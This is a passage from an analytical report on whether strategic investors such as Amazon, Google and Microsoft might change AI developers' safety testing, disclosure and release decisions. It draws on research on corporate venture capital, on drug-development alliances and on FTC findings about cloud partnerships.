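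The OECD suggests two interpretations. The first is that corporations increasingly back start-ups whose technology complements their own products, and that the start-ups gradually adapt their work to the investor's platform. This spreads the start-ups' technology at first but may turn them away from more independent or disruptive research. An AI developer in this position might assign many of its engineers to making models run well on one investor's chips, leaving fewer people for other work, including safety research.

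The other interpretation is that corporations with record profits and high share prices began to invest mainly for financial return. The OECD thinks this would lead to fewer but potentially more important innovations. A corporation that invests this way behaves more like an ordinary venture fund and has less reason to interfere in a developer's technical decisions. Corporate-backed start-ups were more likely to be taken over, though rarely by the corporation that had funded them. This fits the financial interpretation slightly better but doesn't settle the question, because a corporation can profit from a start-up's dependence on its platform without owning the whole company.

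The older and newer studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Chemmanur and colleagues' firms had all received venture money by 2004, while the OECD's database covers companies founded since 2000, a period in which a few very large corporations came to dominate investment in digital sectors. Software probably matters too, since even the older study found no benefit in software. The older study's exclusion of private firms is a less likely explanation, because Chemmanur and colleagues also found extra patents when they included those firms.

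The timing of the investment may be just as important. In the older study, corporate-backed firms received their first venture funding at an average age of two. The corporations in the OECD study preferred start-ups that already had large patent portfolios, which take time to build. Kim and Park found that corporate investment does little for innovation when it comes late.

The OECD's result is probably the better guide to AI developers because it is more recent and covers more digital investors. But few if any of the 44,000 start-ups can have received anything like the $18 billion Amazon has put into Anthropic. At that scale, the investor also depends on the developer, and neither study can show how this mutual dependence changes their behaviour.

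### How long an investor's patience lasts

Many corporate funds stop investing long before an independent fund would have to, although Chemmanur and colleagues expect them to be patient, partly because they have no fixed closing date. Ma studied 381 corporate venture units that American public companies launched between 1980 and 2006. Half had stopped investing in new start-ups within about four years, and the average was six.

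Companies tended to start these units when their own research was going badly. A fall of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies) in a company's new patent applications made it about 26% more likely to start a unit that year. A fall of one standard deviation in citations to its new patents made it 34% more likely.

To test whether poor managers had caused both the weak research and the new venture unit, Ma measured how outdated a company's existing knowledge had become, which its current managers could hardly have influenced. Ma found the same pattern with this measure. Companies then closed the units when their own research began to recover. Neither failures among the start-ups nor a change of chief executive explained the closures.

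An investor may therefore lose interest in a start-up that has done nothing wrong. If Google's Gemini models pulled clearly ahead of Claude, Google would have less to learn from Anthropic and perhaps less reason to invest more in it. Anthropic could then be unable to afford a delay for safety testing that a patient investor would have funded.

But the corporations Ma studied mostly wanted access to new technology, whereas Amazon and Google also earn large sums by supplying Anthropic with computing power. That income gives them a reason to stay invested even if their own models improve. Ma also counted a unit as closed when it stopped backing new start-ups, so a closed unit may still have supported the ones it already owned shares in.

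Corporations can also stop investing because of the wider economy. IESE, a Spanish business school, reported that only 56% of the previous year's corporate investors backed start-ups again in 2023, after interest rates had risen and Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed. That year, 65 new corporate venture units opened, so a start-up that lost an investor might have found another, but probably not on the same terms or with the same technical help.

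Corporations that stay with a failing firm may gain knowledge from it even if they lose their money. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) found that failed corporate-backed start-ups held relatively many patents in fields where their investor had none, and that investors later built on this knowledge in their own work. This helps to explain why a corporation would tolerate failure, but it also means that the investor may stop doing so once it has learned what it wanted to know.

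### Technical risk and danger to others

Chemmanur and colleagues describe corporate-backed firms as riskier than others because they come from industries whose share prices rise and fall more sharply with the stock market. That is a financial risk to investors, not a danger to other people. A start-up that spends three years on an unproven type of battery may waste its investors' money, but if it then sells the battery without checking whether it catches fire, it endangers its customers. An investor could willingly fund the research and still insist on the fire test, or could be impatient about both.

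Patent counts can't show which sort of investor a firm has. A patent on detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI model counts as much as one on making the model more capable. If a developer files fewer patents after a corporation invests, its engineers may be spending more time on testing, or they may be adapting its models to the investor's chips. The developer may also be keeping its inventions secret. Chemmanur and colleagues warn that some young firms avoid patents for competitive reasons.

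To measure caution, researchers would need other records, such as how long firms test a product before selling it and how often they cancel one after a bad result. For AI developers, they would also have to judge the quality of the tests, since even a long series of easy tests provides little evidence about safety.

Biotechnology comes closest to providing such evidence, because a firm must show a regulator that its medicine is safe before selling it. A drug company that helps a start-up through the approval process therefore helps it produce evidence of safety, even if the drug company cares only about sales. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much testing is enough, so a cloud provider that wants more sales can help them get a model to market without helping them test it.

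## Studies of disclosure, secrecy and bargaining over control

An investor can press a developer for more testing only if it has some idea what the developer's tests have found. The developer may not want to share those results, particularly if the investor sells AI models of its own. Management and finance researchers have studied this reluctance in other industries. Their work focused on commercial secrets, which a developer's safety results can also reveal.

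### The disclosure problem

Suppose a start-up has found a cheaper way to make a medical sensor and wants money from a large sensor manufacturer. The manufacturer won't invest until it has seen that the method works, but by then it may be able to use the method without investing. Showing the method to a venture fund is safer because the fund has no factory in which to use it. A patent also helps, because it lets the start-up sue anyone who copies the invention, however they learned about it.

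Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, studied 1,646 start-ups funded during the 1990s to examine how this problem affects which investments happen. They found that where the law protected inventions weakly, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, the corporation was more likely to invest in such a start-up.

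The result also makes the studies of patents and corporate money harder to interpret. If the start-ups with most to fear from a corporation never accept its money, the corporate-backed firms that researchers observe will be those that were relatively safe from copying. Comparing them with other firms could understate the risk that corporate investors pose to a start-up with no protection against copying.

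AI developers are probably among the firms whose intellectual property is weakly protected. A rival that learned how a developer trained its latest model could use the method in its own data centres, where the developer would struggle to prove copying. Dushnitsky and Shaver's evidence suggests that competitors should therefore rarely invest in AI developers, but Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

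### Why firms accept investors that could copy them

A start-up may accept the danger of taking a corporation's money because it needs something that safer investors can't provide. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. The firms worked in medicine, biotechnology, communications, electronics and software. All had attracted professional investors, so most probably had some choice about whose money to take. Corporations took part in about one round in five, and 55% of the firms had a corporate investor at some point.

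Katila and colleagues estimated how much the probability of a corporate investment rose when each of several factors increased by one standard deviation:

| Factor | How they measured it | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Size of the funding round | +10% |
| Need for manufacturing | Fixed assets relative to sales in the industry | +4% |
| Later timing | Number of the funding round | +4% |
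| Protection by secrecy | Survey of research managers in the industry | +2% |
| Protection by patents | The same survey | No significant effect |

The need for money mattered most. Corporations can invest more than most venture funds, which limit how much they put into any one company. The need for manufacturing also mattered, because factories are slow and expensive to build and venture funds have none to share. An AI developer's need for computing power resembles both needs, and probably explains why Anthropic took money from two companies that compete with it.

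Some of these measures are rough. A corporation's participation may itself make a round larger, so the size of the round may partly result from the investment. The survey recorded how well secrecy worked across an industry in 1994, rather than how carefully each start-up guarded its secrets. Katila and colleagues studied who invested but not what happened afterwards, so their results suggest which defences founders rely on but don't show whether those defences worked.

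In this research, secrecy means legal protection for trade secrets, such as agreements that forbid a partner to share or misuse what it learns. Timing means waiting until a later funding round to accept corporate money. In its first round, a start-up may have little more than an idea, which an investor can copy or steer towards its own needs. By the fourth, it may have a finished product, customers and earlier investors who will object if a corporation tries to exploit it. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up that accepts corporate money too early can end up as the corporation's development department.

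Waiting to take a corporate investment until a product is finished probably protects an AI developer less than it protects a maker of surgical instruments. The instrument maker can sell a finished design for years, but the AI developer has to keep training new models. An investor that arrives after one model is finished will still be there while the methods behind the next are unfinished and easy to copy.

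Patents made no difference, which is surprising given Dushnitsky and Shaver's result, but the two studies asked different questions. Dushnitsky and Shaver looked at corporations in the start-up's own industry, which are best able to copy it, while Katila and colleagues counted all corporate investors. Patents may also reassure the start-up but make it less attractive to a corporation hoping to learn from it, so that the two effects cancel out. Katila and colleagues add that a patent application publishes details that a young firm might prefer to hide.

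### Leaks to rivals

An investor can pass a firm's secrets to a competitor it has also funded. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) looked for signs of this among 147 American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. The start-ups had little formal protection against their investors, because venture funds usually refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements.

Pahnke and colleagues counted two start-ups as linked if they competed in the same field, such as cardiology, and had recently received money from the same venture fund. In a given year, 53% of the firms had at least one such link. They then counted how many new devices each firm got past the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a device before anyone can sell it. The average firm got about one approval every two years. A first link to a competitor was associated with 30% fewer approvals,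 which would mean roughly one every three years.

The size of the difference depended on which firm the shared investor seemed to favour. A first link was associated with 55% fewer approvals when the investor had funded the competitor in more rounds than the firm itself, and with almost no difference when it had funded the firm in more rounds. Firms further from the investor than their competitors had 56% fewer approvals after a first link, while nearer firms had 21% more.

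One would expect this if investors passed information from less favoured firms to more favoured ones. But an investor might also give its favourite more time and better introductions, and the other firm would fall behind even without a leak. Patent citations provide somewhat more direct evidence. After two competitors came to share an investor, they cited each other's patents about four times as often as before. Citations between firms that did not compete also rose, but less than threefold.

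The 30% figure depends on the assumption that the first link does much more harm than later ones. When Pahnke and colleagues used a simple count of links instead, they found no significant effect. They also compared linked firms with similar unlinked ones before and after the link formed. The linked firms again did worse, but with only 420 yearly observations the result was of borderline statistical significance. Sharing an investor with a competitor probably does some harm, but the amount is uncertain.

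All these investors were venture capital firms, with no devices of their own to sell. A strategic investor could use the information in its own business. Masulis and Nahata mention that in 2002 CCBN.com, which ran online communications between companies and their shareholders, accused its largest investor, Thomson Financial, of using confidential information from CCBN's board meetings to compete against it.

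Hamm, Jung and Park (2021), in *Corporate venture capital, disclosure, and financial reporting*, cite a more recent case involving Amazon's Alexa Fund, which invests in start-ups. More than two dozen entrepreneurs and investors interviewed by the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that Amazon had launched products that competed with companies the fund had backed or merely met. The accusers had a grievance, and a large company may well have already been developing a similar product. Still, a founder who has read the allegations might decide to tell Amazon less.

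Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle pass information from either one to the other. Pahnke and colleagues' results suggest that the developer Amazon favours less would be at greater risk, but it isn't obvious which one that is. Amazon owns a larger percentage of Anthropic but has paid more for its stake in OpenAI. None of this research suggests that Amazon has passed information between them.

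### Bargaining over board seats and price

A start-up that accepts a competitor's money can still limit what the competitor sees and controls. Masulis and Nahata studied 177 start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2001 and found that competing investors got a smaller share of board seats than complementary ones. They classified investors using a directory that sorts technology companies by more than 3,000 product codes, and counted an investor as a competitor if its parent company shared a detailed product code with the start-up. By this definition, 45% of the corporate investors were competitors and 52% were complementary.

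Half or more of the corporate investors had no board seat at all. What varied more was how many seats the company's own managers kept and how much the investor paid:

| Average | Competing investors | Complementary investors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of board seats held by the company's own managers | 30.7% | 24.8% |
| Price paid per 1% of the company | $1.60 million | $1 million |
| Price paid, relative to the later public offering | 49% | 30% |

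The difference in board seats is statistically significant but not large. On a board of seven, it comes to less than half a seat.

The groups differed more strikingly in price, with competing investors paying an average of $1.60 million for each 1%, which valued the start-ups at $160 million, compared with $100 million for complementary investors. A few expensive deals may explain much of this gap, since the median competing investor paid 30% of the public offering price and the median complementary investor paid 25%. But the start-ups with competing investors don't seem to have been much more expensive in general, because venture funds paid about the same relative price in both groups.

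Masulis and Nahata suggest that competitors pay more despite getting less control because they want information. A company that makes similar products can apply what it learns directly, so it will pay extra for a close look at the start-up even without a vote on the board. If so, taking away an investor's votes limits what it can decide but doesn't remove its main reason for investing. Amazon and Google may therefore still get much of what they wanted from their non-voting shares in Anthropic.

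Corporate investors may also have reasons to stay off a board. Some told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a seat, because a director's duty to the start-up can conflict with the interests of the director's employer. An investor without a seat is freer to pursue its own interests. The conflict is worst when the investor competes with the start-up, so the pattern that Masulis and Nahata found could partly reflect investors declining seats rather than founders refusing to grant them.

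Another common defence is to have a neutral lead investor, meaning a venture fund that organises the deal and invests the most money. Venture funds led the investment in about 88% of the start-ups that Masulis and Nahata studied. Funds that led got a board seat more than 99% of the time, while corporations that led got one about 73% of the time. Start-ups showed the same caution towards corporations across all the investors in their first funding round, giving seats to 83% of the venture funds but only 56% of the corporations.

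Founders can also offer a corporation an observer seat instead of a board seat. One software entrepreneur told Katila and colleagues that it was best to keep corporate investors as advisers or observers, so that the board could still meet without them. Relationships with other investors also seem to protect start-ups. Battistini (2015) summarises research by Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger which found that these "social defences" can make up for weak secrecy or poor timing. If a corporation mistreats a start-up, the venture funds backing that start-up may stop offering the corporation deals.

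But a venture fund that has backed a competitor isn't neutral, and 133 of the 751 funds in Pahnke and colleagues' study had backed competing firms. One entrepreneur whose investor had also backed a competitor said, "I never knew whose interest my board members were looking out for".

Masulis and Nahata had to rely on documents that companies publish when they go public, so they could study only start-ups that succeeded. If a competing investor had ruined a start-up by copying its product, that start-up would probably never have gone public and so wouldn't appear in the data. The terms they describe may therefore be better than those that most start-ups get. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the successful group, since investors compete to fund them, but they need far more from their investors than these start-ups did.

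### What parent companies tell the public

Shareholders and regulators often learn little about corporate venture investments. Hamm and colleagues studied 115 listed American companies that owned 133 corporate venture units between 1996 and 2017. They searched the companies' annual reports, other stock market filings, press releases and websites. They found that companies had disclosed nothing about their venture programmes in almost half of cases, counting each company once per year.

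One reason for not disclosing an investment is its size. A listed company has to report events that matter to its shareholders, and an investment of $10 million hardly matters to a company worth $100 billion. Competition seems to be another reason. Companies that did report on their programmes disclosed less when they invested outside their main industry, perhaps because rivals could infer from such investments where the company plans to go next. *How Transparent are Firms about their Corporate Venture Capital Investments?* (2018), an earlier summary of the research, adds that parent companies disclosed more when they had invested larger amounts and when their industry was less competitive. It also raises the possibility that some companies keep quiet because the investments are worse than their shareholders would expect.

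Corporate venture deals often become public, but usually because one of the parties chose to announce them. In *Voluntary Disclosure of Corporate Venture Capital Investments*, Mohamed and Schwienbacher (2016) searched news archives for a random sample of 1,000 investments made between 2002 and 2012. The venture unit, its parent or the start-up had announced about two-thirds of them. The researchers then checked 30% of the announced deals against the filings that companies must make after major events, and found none of them there.

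Even then, the terms often stay private. Hamm and colleagues studied start-ups that were later bought outright by their corporate investors, and in most cases an outsider still couldn't work out how much the corporation had originally invested.

The largest investments in AI developers are too big for the investors to leave out of their accounts, and Anthropic had to publish Amazon's and Google's stakes before its shares began trading in November 2026. The public therefore knows more about the value of these stakes than about that of most corporate venture investments. But it can't tell from a stake's value which test results the investor has seen, or whether the investor asked the developer to move faster or to wait.

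### What this could mean for safety information

The researchers in these studies counted investments, board seats, patents, approved products and company filings. None of them tested how a strategic investor affects the sharing of safety information, but their results suggest two opposing effects.

A developer that fears leaks could tell its investors less. Suppose it finds that its new model can plan a cyberattack that its previous model couldn't. This finding would warn an investor that resells the model to its own customers, but it would also show the investor's AI researchers how far ahead the developer is, and the details of the test may give them clues about how it got ahead. The developer might therefore report only that the model passed or failed, or share the details only with a few people who don't work on competing models.

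The developer might also wait to share results with the investor until the model is nearly ready for release, as start-ups wait for later funding rounds. The investor would then have less time to copy anything. But the developer may have announced a release date by then, and an investor alarmed by the results would have little chance to change the decision to release.

A competing investor probably has a smaller effect on what a developer tells the public. Rivals that own no shares in the developer can also read anything it publishes, so it has reason to hold back sensitive details whoever its investors are. A competing investor would make a difference mainly if its private knowledge helped it understand a published result that other rivals couldn't use.

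On the other hand, an investor that insists on seeing test results gives them a second review. A cloud provider has engineers who can judge whether the tests were hard enough, and it has its own customers to worry about. It may notice a weakness that the developer's staff missed or were too rushed to pursue. How much it can see depends partly on its contracts, which may give it access to the developer's data that an ordinary shareholder would lack.

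Sharing safety results with an investor is useful only if the investor is willing to object. An investor that earns more from an early release than it would lose in an accident might say nothing about an alarming result. It may also have promised to keep the result confidential, in which case regulators and the public would not learn about it from the investor.

Leaks could improve safety in some cases. People in the surgical device industry told Pahnke and colleagues that investors passed on two main kinds of information, product designs and knowledge of how to satisfy the regulator, the second of which can help a competitor get a device approved. If an investor in two AI developers learned that one had found a dangerous behaviour in its model, the investor could warn the other to test for it, and fewer dangerous models might reach the public. But if the warning also revealed how the first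 developer had trained its model, that developer would have good reason to tell the investor less the next time.

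## Drug development as a comparison: who stops a risky project

Small biotechnology firms often discover a drug and then sign a contract, called an alliance, in which a large pharmaceutical company pays to develop the drug in return for the right to sell it. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough write in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* that biotechnology companies rely heavily on alliances to finance their research. Like a cloud provider, the pharmaceutical company supplies money, reaches customers and may sell competing products.

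Drug companies also decide several times whether to continue a project. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether a drug is safe, typically on fewer than 30 people. Phase 2 trials test whether it works, on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials may involve thousands. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) quotes average costs at large firms of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases. If a company gives up on a drug, the next phase never starts, so outsiders can usually see the decision and researchers can count how often this happens.

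The main structural difference is that an alliance usually funds one project, while Amazon and Google own shares in all of Anthropic. A drug company can withdraw from a single drug more easily than a shareholder can withdraw from a single model.

### Money and the right to decide

An alliance contract has to settle who makes decisions such as how to run the trials. A contract may divide up as many as 25 of these control rights, and the drug company normally gets most of them, according to The Business of Biotechnology, a website about the industry. In *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, Lerner and Merges examined 200 alliance contracts and three case studies and found that better-funded biotechnology firms keep more control rights.

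The pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a research unit can lose ownership because it lacks cash. The evidence was ambiguous on whether a firm keeps more control, as one might expect, when its drug is closer to approval.

Giving up control because money is short may lead to worse results. *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005) summarises research by Lerner and Tsai on alliances that biotech firms signed when it was hard to raise money from investors. These contracts gave most of the rights to the drug company, and the alliances were less likely to produce an approved drug. The drug companies may have used their control badly, or perhaps only biotech firms with weak drugs accepted such terms.

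### Small firms that keep going

Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with small ones that had annual revenue of at most $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development. They also split the small firms into those with more than $30 million in cash and those with less.

| | Established firms | Small firms with less cash | Small firms with more cash |
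|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of these, entered phase 3 within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The small firms with more cash moved three-quarters of their drugs into phase 2, but only one of those 31 drugs reached phase 3. Their drugs also seem to have worked less well. In phase 2, tumours shrank in about 4% of their patients, compared with 12% at established firms. The FDA eventually approved 29% of the established firms' drugs that entered phase 2 within two years, compared with 8.5% of the small firms' drugs that did so.

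Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' personal interest in continuing. Let p be the chance that phase 2 succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get for the drug if it stopped now. The owners should want to continue if

pX − I ≥ A.

A manager whose job or expertise depends on the drug also gets a private benefit b from continuing, and so continues if

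pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose a trial costs $24 million, success would be worth $200 million and the abandoned drug would be worth nothing. The owners should want to continue only if the chance of success is at least 12%. If continuing is worth another $6 million to the manager, a 9% chance is enough for the manager to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein note that this extra value could also represent over-optimism. Senior managers at an established company have less reason to favour any one drug, because they can put the money into another.

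Adjusting for market size and the novelty of the drug hardly changed the results, so small firms don't seem to have accepted worse odds for the chance of a bigger payoff. The few drugs they did bring to market also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for those of established firms.

These results suggest that an investor could make a developer less willing to stop a risky project by giving it plenty of money and no supervision. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic are fairly close to this arrangement, although their contracts may give them other kinds of influence. However, cash wasn't randomly assigned to the small drug firms. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that firms may have raised more cash when share prices in the industry were high, and the firms that did so may have differed in other ways.

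### Whether a large partner acts as a brake

Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that drug companies with many other projects stopped their small partners from continuing bad ones. About 62% of the small firms' drugs were already in some kind of alliance at phase 1, and these were about as likely to move forward as those the firms were developing alone.

Guedj's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, looks at the same question from the large company's side. It covers 4,057 drugs that 40 large companies sponsored between 1984 and 2001, including 447 that they developed in alliances with the smaller companies that had discovered them. The large companies continued their alliance projects more often than their in-house ones, even though the alliance projects were less likely to succeed.

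Guedj's explanation is that a company can drop its own drug as soon as something better comes along, but may have promised a partner by contract to keep an alliance project going. Spending on alliance projects also depended less on how much cash the company had and what else it was working on. Part of the difference in success may be a selection effect, since *Strategic Alliances and the Boundaries of the Firm* found that companies use alliances for projects riskier than their main business. But the extra risk wouldn't explain why companies were slower to stop those projects.

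Danzon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about alliances. They followed about 1,900 drugs from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000, counting each disease a drug was meant to treat as a separate attempt. Overall, 88% of attempts passed phase 1, 73% passed phase 2 and 61% passed phase 3. Alliances made no significant difference in phase 1, but drugs developed in alliances were 9 percentage points more likely to pass phase 2 and 14 points more likely to pass phase 3.

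Danzon and colleagues think the main reason is that large companies have more experience of running big, complicated trials. Small firms' drugs did 13 points better than average in phase 2 when the partner was large, and medium-sized firms' drugs did 15 points better in phase 3. But the data can't show whether large companies improve the drugs' chances or just choose better drugs. The figures are also an imperfect measure of caution, because a drug that a company abandons counts as a failure, so a partner that was reluctant to stop anything could raise the success rate in phase 2. This matters less in phase 3, because Danzon and colleagues treat passing it as equivalent to FDA approval.

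Danzon and colleagues mostly compared alliances with firms working alone, while Guedj compared alliances with a large company's own projects. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Danzon and colleagues also found that large companies did better with drugs they had licensed from others than with their own. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) describes the evidence as mixed. Guedj's study is probably the better guide to the narrower question of who stops a bad project, because it compares how often the same companies continued each type of project as well as how often the projects succeeded.

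A partner may also become less willing to stop as it spends more. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2023) found that companies were more likely to advance a drug to the next phase if its trial had taken unexpectedly long or if changes in exchange rates had made it more expensive. Exchange rates don't affect whether a drug works, so the companies seem to have been influenced by money they could no longer get back. An investor that has put billions of dollars into a developer could make the same mistake.

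### Stopping a drug because it might succeed

In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with its product Acthar, which treats conditions including a rare and serious form of epilepsy in infants. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, argued that Questcor had bought the rights to protect its monopoly.

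*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) investigated how common this is by following 16,015 drug projects before and after any change of owner. It called a project overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. After a takeover, an overlapping project had about a 13.4% chance of making recorded progress in a given year, which is 23.4% lower than the 17.5% chance for other acquired projects. The gap came mainly from projects that buyers dropped immediately, and there was no sign that buyers deliberately slowed the others.

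The pattern fits a competitive motive. Where few rival products were on the market, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to make progress than other acquired projects, but in more crowded markets the difference was not significant. The gap was also concentrated among buyers whose own patents had more than five years left, who had the most to lose from a new competitor.

Cunningham and colleagues tested several more innocent explanations:

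- Buyers might keep only the best of a firm's drugs, but the effect was even larger for firms that had just one.
- They might want the firm's scientists, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive.
- The projects might have been failing already, but there was no decline before the takeover.

Deals for overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the FTC. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to stop the development of a competing drug.

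An investor may stop a project for reasons that have nothing to do with caution, as with the competing investor in the example of a month's delay, so it matters which projects it stops. The buyers in this study controlled the drugs they shut down, whereas Google's non-voting stake doesn't give it that power over Claude. But Questcor didn't need to buy a whole company, so an investor that obtained exclusive rights to a developer's technology might be able to do something similar.

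### How far the comparison holds for AI

The most important difference is that these studies are mostly about drugs that don't work, rather than drugs that are dangerous. Most drugs pass phase 1, which concentrates on safety, and alliances made no overall difference in that phase. Guedj and Scharfstein found that the share of patients who had toxic reactions in phase 1 had no significant effect on the decision to continue, although their sample may have been too small to detect one. A drug company has a selfish reason to abandon a useless drug, because nobody will buy it. A dangerous AI model may work extremely well and make its investors a lot of money, so a partner that is strict about commercial failures may not be strict about safety.

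Drug trials also have fairly clear results. Guedj and Scharfstein chose to study cancer drugs partly because researchers can measure whether tumours shrink, though experts can still disagree about what a trial means. AI developers have no agreed measure for most of the dangers they test for. Managers who want to continue a project therefore have more room to interpret a bad result favourably, and an investor would find it harder to prove them wrong.

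The FDA limits the damage from overconfidence. The cash-rich small firms pushed 31 drugs into phase 2, which used up money and patients' time, but they couldn't sell any without FDA approval. AI developers rarely need such approval, so the same overconfidence could lead them to release a harmful model. Liability is also a weaker check on AI developers. A patient injured by a drug can usually identify the company that made it, but someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

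Lerner and Merges's finding probably carries over best to AI, because a firm that is short of money has a weak bargaining position in any industry. Small firms' attachment to their only drug may carry over less directly, because an AI developer that holds back one model still has older models to sell and new ones in training. But the developer would be in much the same position as a single-drug firm if the safety evidence suggested that it should stop building more capable models altogether.

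## What the investment contracts require: money, computing power and information

Besides shares, an investor's agreement with an AI developer includes contracts that set how much computing power the developer must buy, what it must tell the investor, and what has to happen before the investor pays the next instalment. Most of these contracts are secret, but parts of some have become public.

This section draws on two sources. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by technology staff at the FTC, a competition regulator, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The other source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to list the company's shares, together with its exhibits and later amendments. The FTC saw more of what investors learn about a developer, while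 Anthropic's filing is much more specific about money.

### Access to decisions, models and accounts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and internal documents, and they supplied material until September. At least one partnership allowed the cloud provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice gives an investor time to argue against a planned delay before the public hears about it, though it doesn't give the investor a veto.

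The cloud providers could also learn a lot about how the developers worked. Several partnerships gave them access to the developers' core technology, sometimes with a right to test it or sell products based on it. Internal documents described direct access to the specifications of new models and to the methods for building, testing and deploying them. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete, and at least one planned to train models on its partner's outputs.

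At least one partnership also let employees of one company work inside the other, where they might spend most of their time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer working inside a developer could see how thoroughly it tests its models, which a shareholder could not learn from the accounts. The engineer could also learn how to copy the models. The same risk made the start-ups that Dushnitsky and Shaver studied wary of corporations in their own industry.

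Developers seem to have shared financial information more routinely. At least one provider saw weekly revenue figures and counts of its partner's customers, and at least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data. An investor with weekly figures would know within days how much a delayed model was costing, but it might not know the reason for the delay. The FTC did not list safety test results as a separate kind of information that developers had to share. However, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson said regular meetings would continue, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

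An investor's access to a developer's technology can weaken the developer's independence even if the investor never gives it an instruction. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have the rights, staff, computing power and data to continue the work alone. If OpenAI had then stopped work on a model because it seemed dangerous, Microsoft might have been able to continue that work. Microsoft might well have stopped too, but OpenAI could not have been sure that its own decision would end the model's development.

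### The cost of leaving

A developer that disagrees with its cloud provider can in principle move to another, but the FTC identified several obstacles. Some contracts restricted the use of other providers. Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips would have to replace them if it changed clouds. Software written for one type of chip often has to be rewritten for another.

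OpenAI's early history gives some idea of how long it takes to move to another cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. It was far smaller then. Developers today have more engineers to handle a move, but also far more to move and many customers who would notice an interruption.

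The FTC's published study blacks out the five companies' trade secrets, so the public often can't tell which partnership a finding refers to, and "at least one" may mean only one. The staff made no judgement about whether anyone had broken the law, and said their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, accepted that the study gave a more detailed view of the partnerships than anyone had published before, but described it as based on "snapshots" and dissented from the part about possible effects on competition, including switching costs. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined her statement. Their dissent does not challenge most of the study's account of the contract terms.

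### Spending that returns to the investor

All three partnerships committed the developer to spend money on its investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends all of it on the provider's computing power, which costs the provider $2.5 billion to supply. The provider has then obtained $4 billion worth of shares for $2.5 billion. In one provider's documents, the first reason listed for the partnership was the chance of a large cloud commitment. A provider also observed that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could rent the equipment to someone else or use it itself.

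At least one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract. The FTC found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

The commitments have since grown much faster than the investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts that Anthropic reported in November 2026. The table compares them with the investments described earlier and with the FTC's figures, which come from press reports and company announcements up to early 2025.

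| | Invested by early 2025 | Spending committed by then | Invested by November 2026 | Minimum spending now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to its latest $4 billion | About $18 billion | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | About $33 billion | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
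| Microsoft | None | None | Up to $5 billion, plus a share of the November placement | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |

In the early partnerships, a developer promised to pay the investor roughly as much as it had invested. Anthropic has now promised Amazon about six times Amazon's investment and Google almost four times Google's. Calling these deals "circular" is therefore less accurate than it was, because Anthropic will have to pay most of these bills with money from customers or other investors. Its dependence on Amazon now comes more from having to earn enough to pay Amazon than from needing Amazon's next investment.

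Amazon's shares in Anthropic still matter to it, even though it also sells Anthropic so much computing power. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). A delay that lowered Anthropic's valuation could reduce Amazon's reported profits even if Anthropic paid every bill on time.

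### How a fixed payment raises the cost of delay

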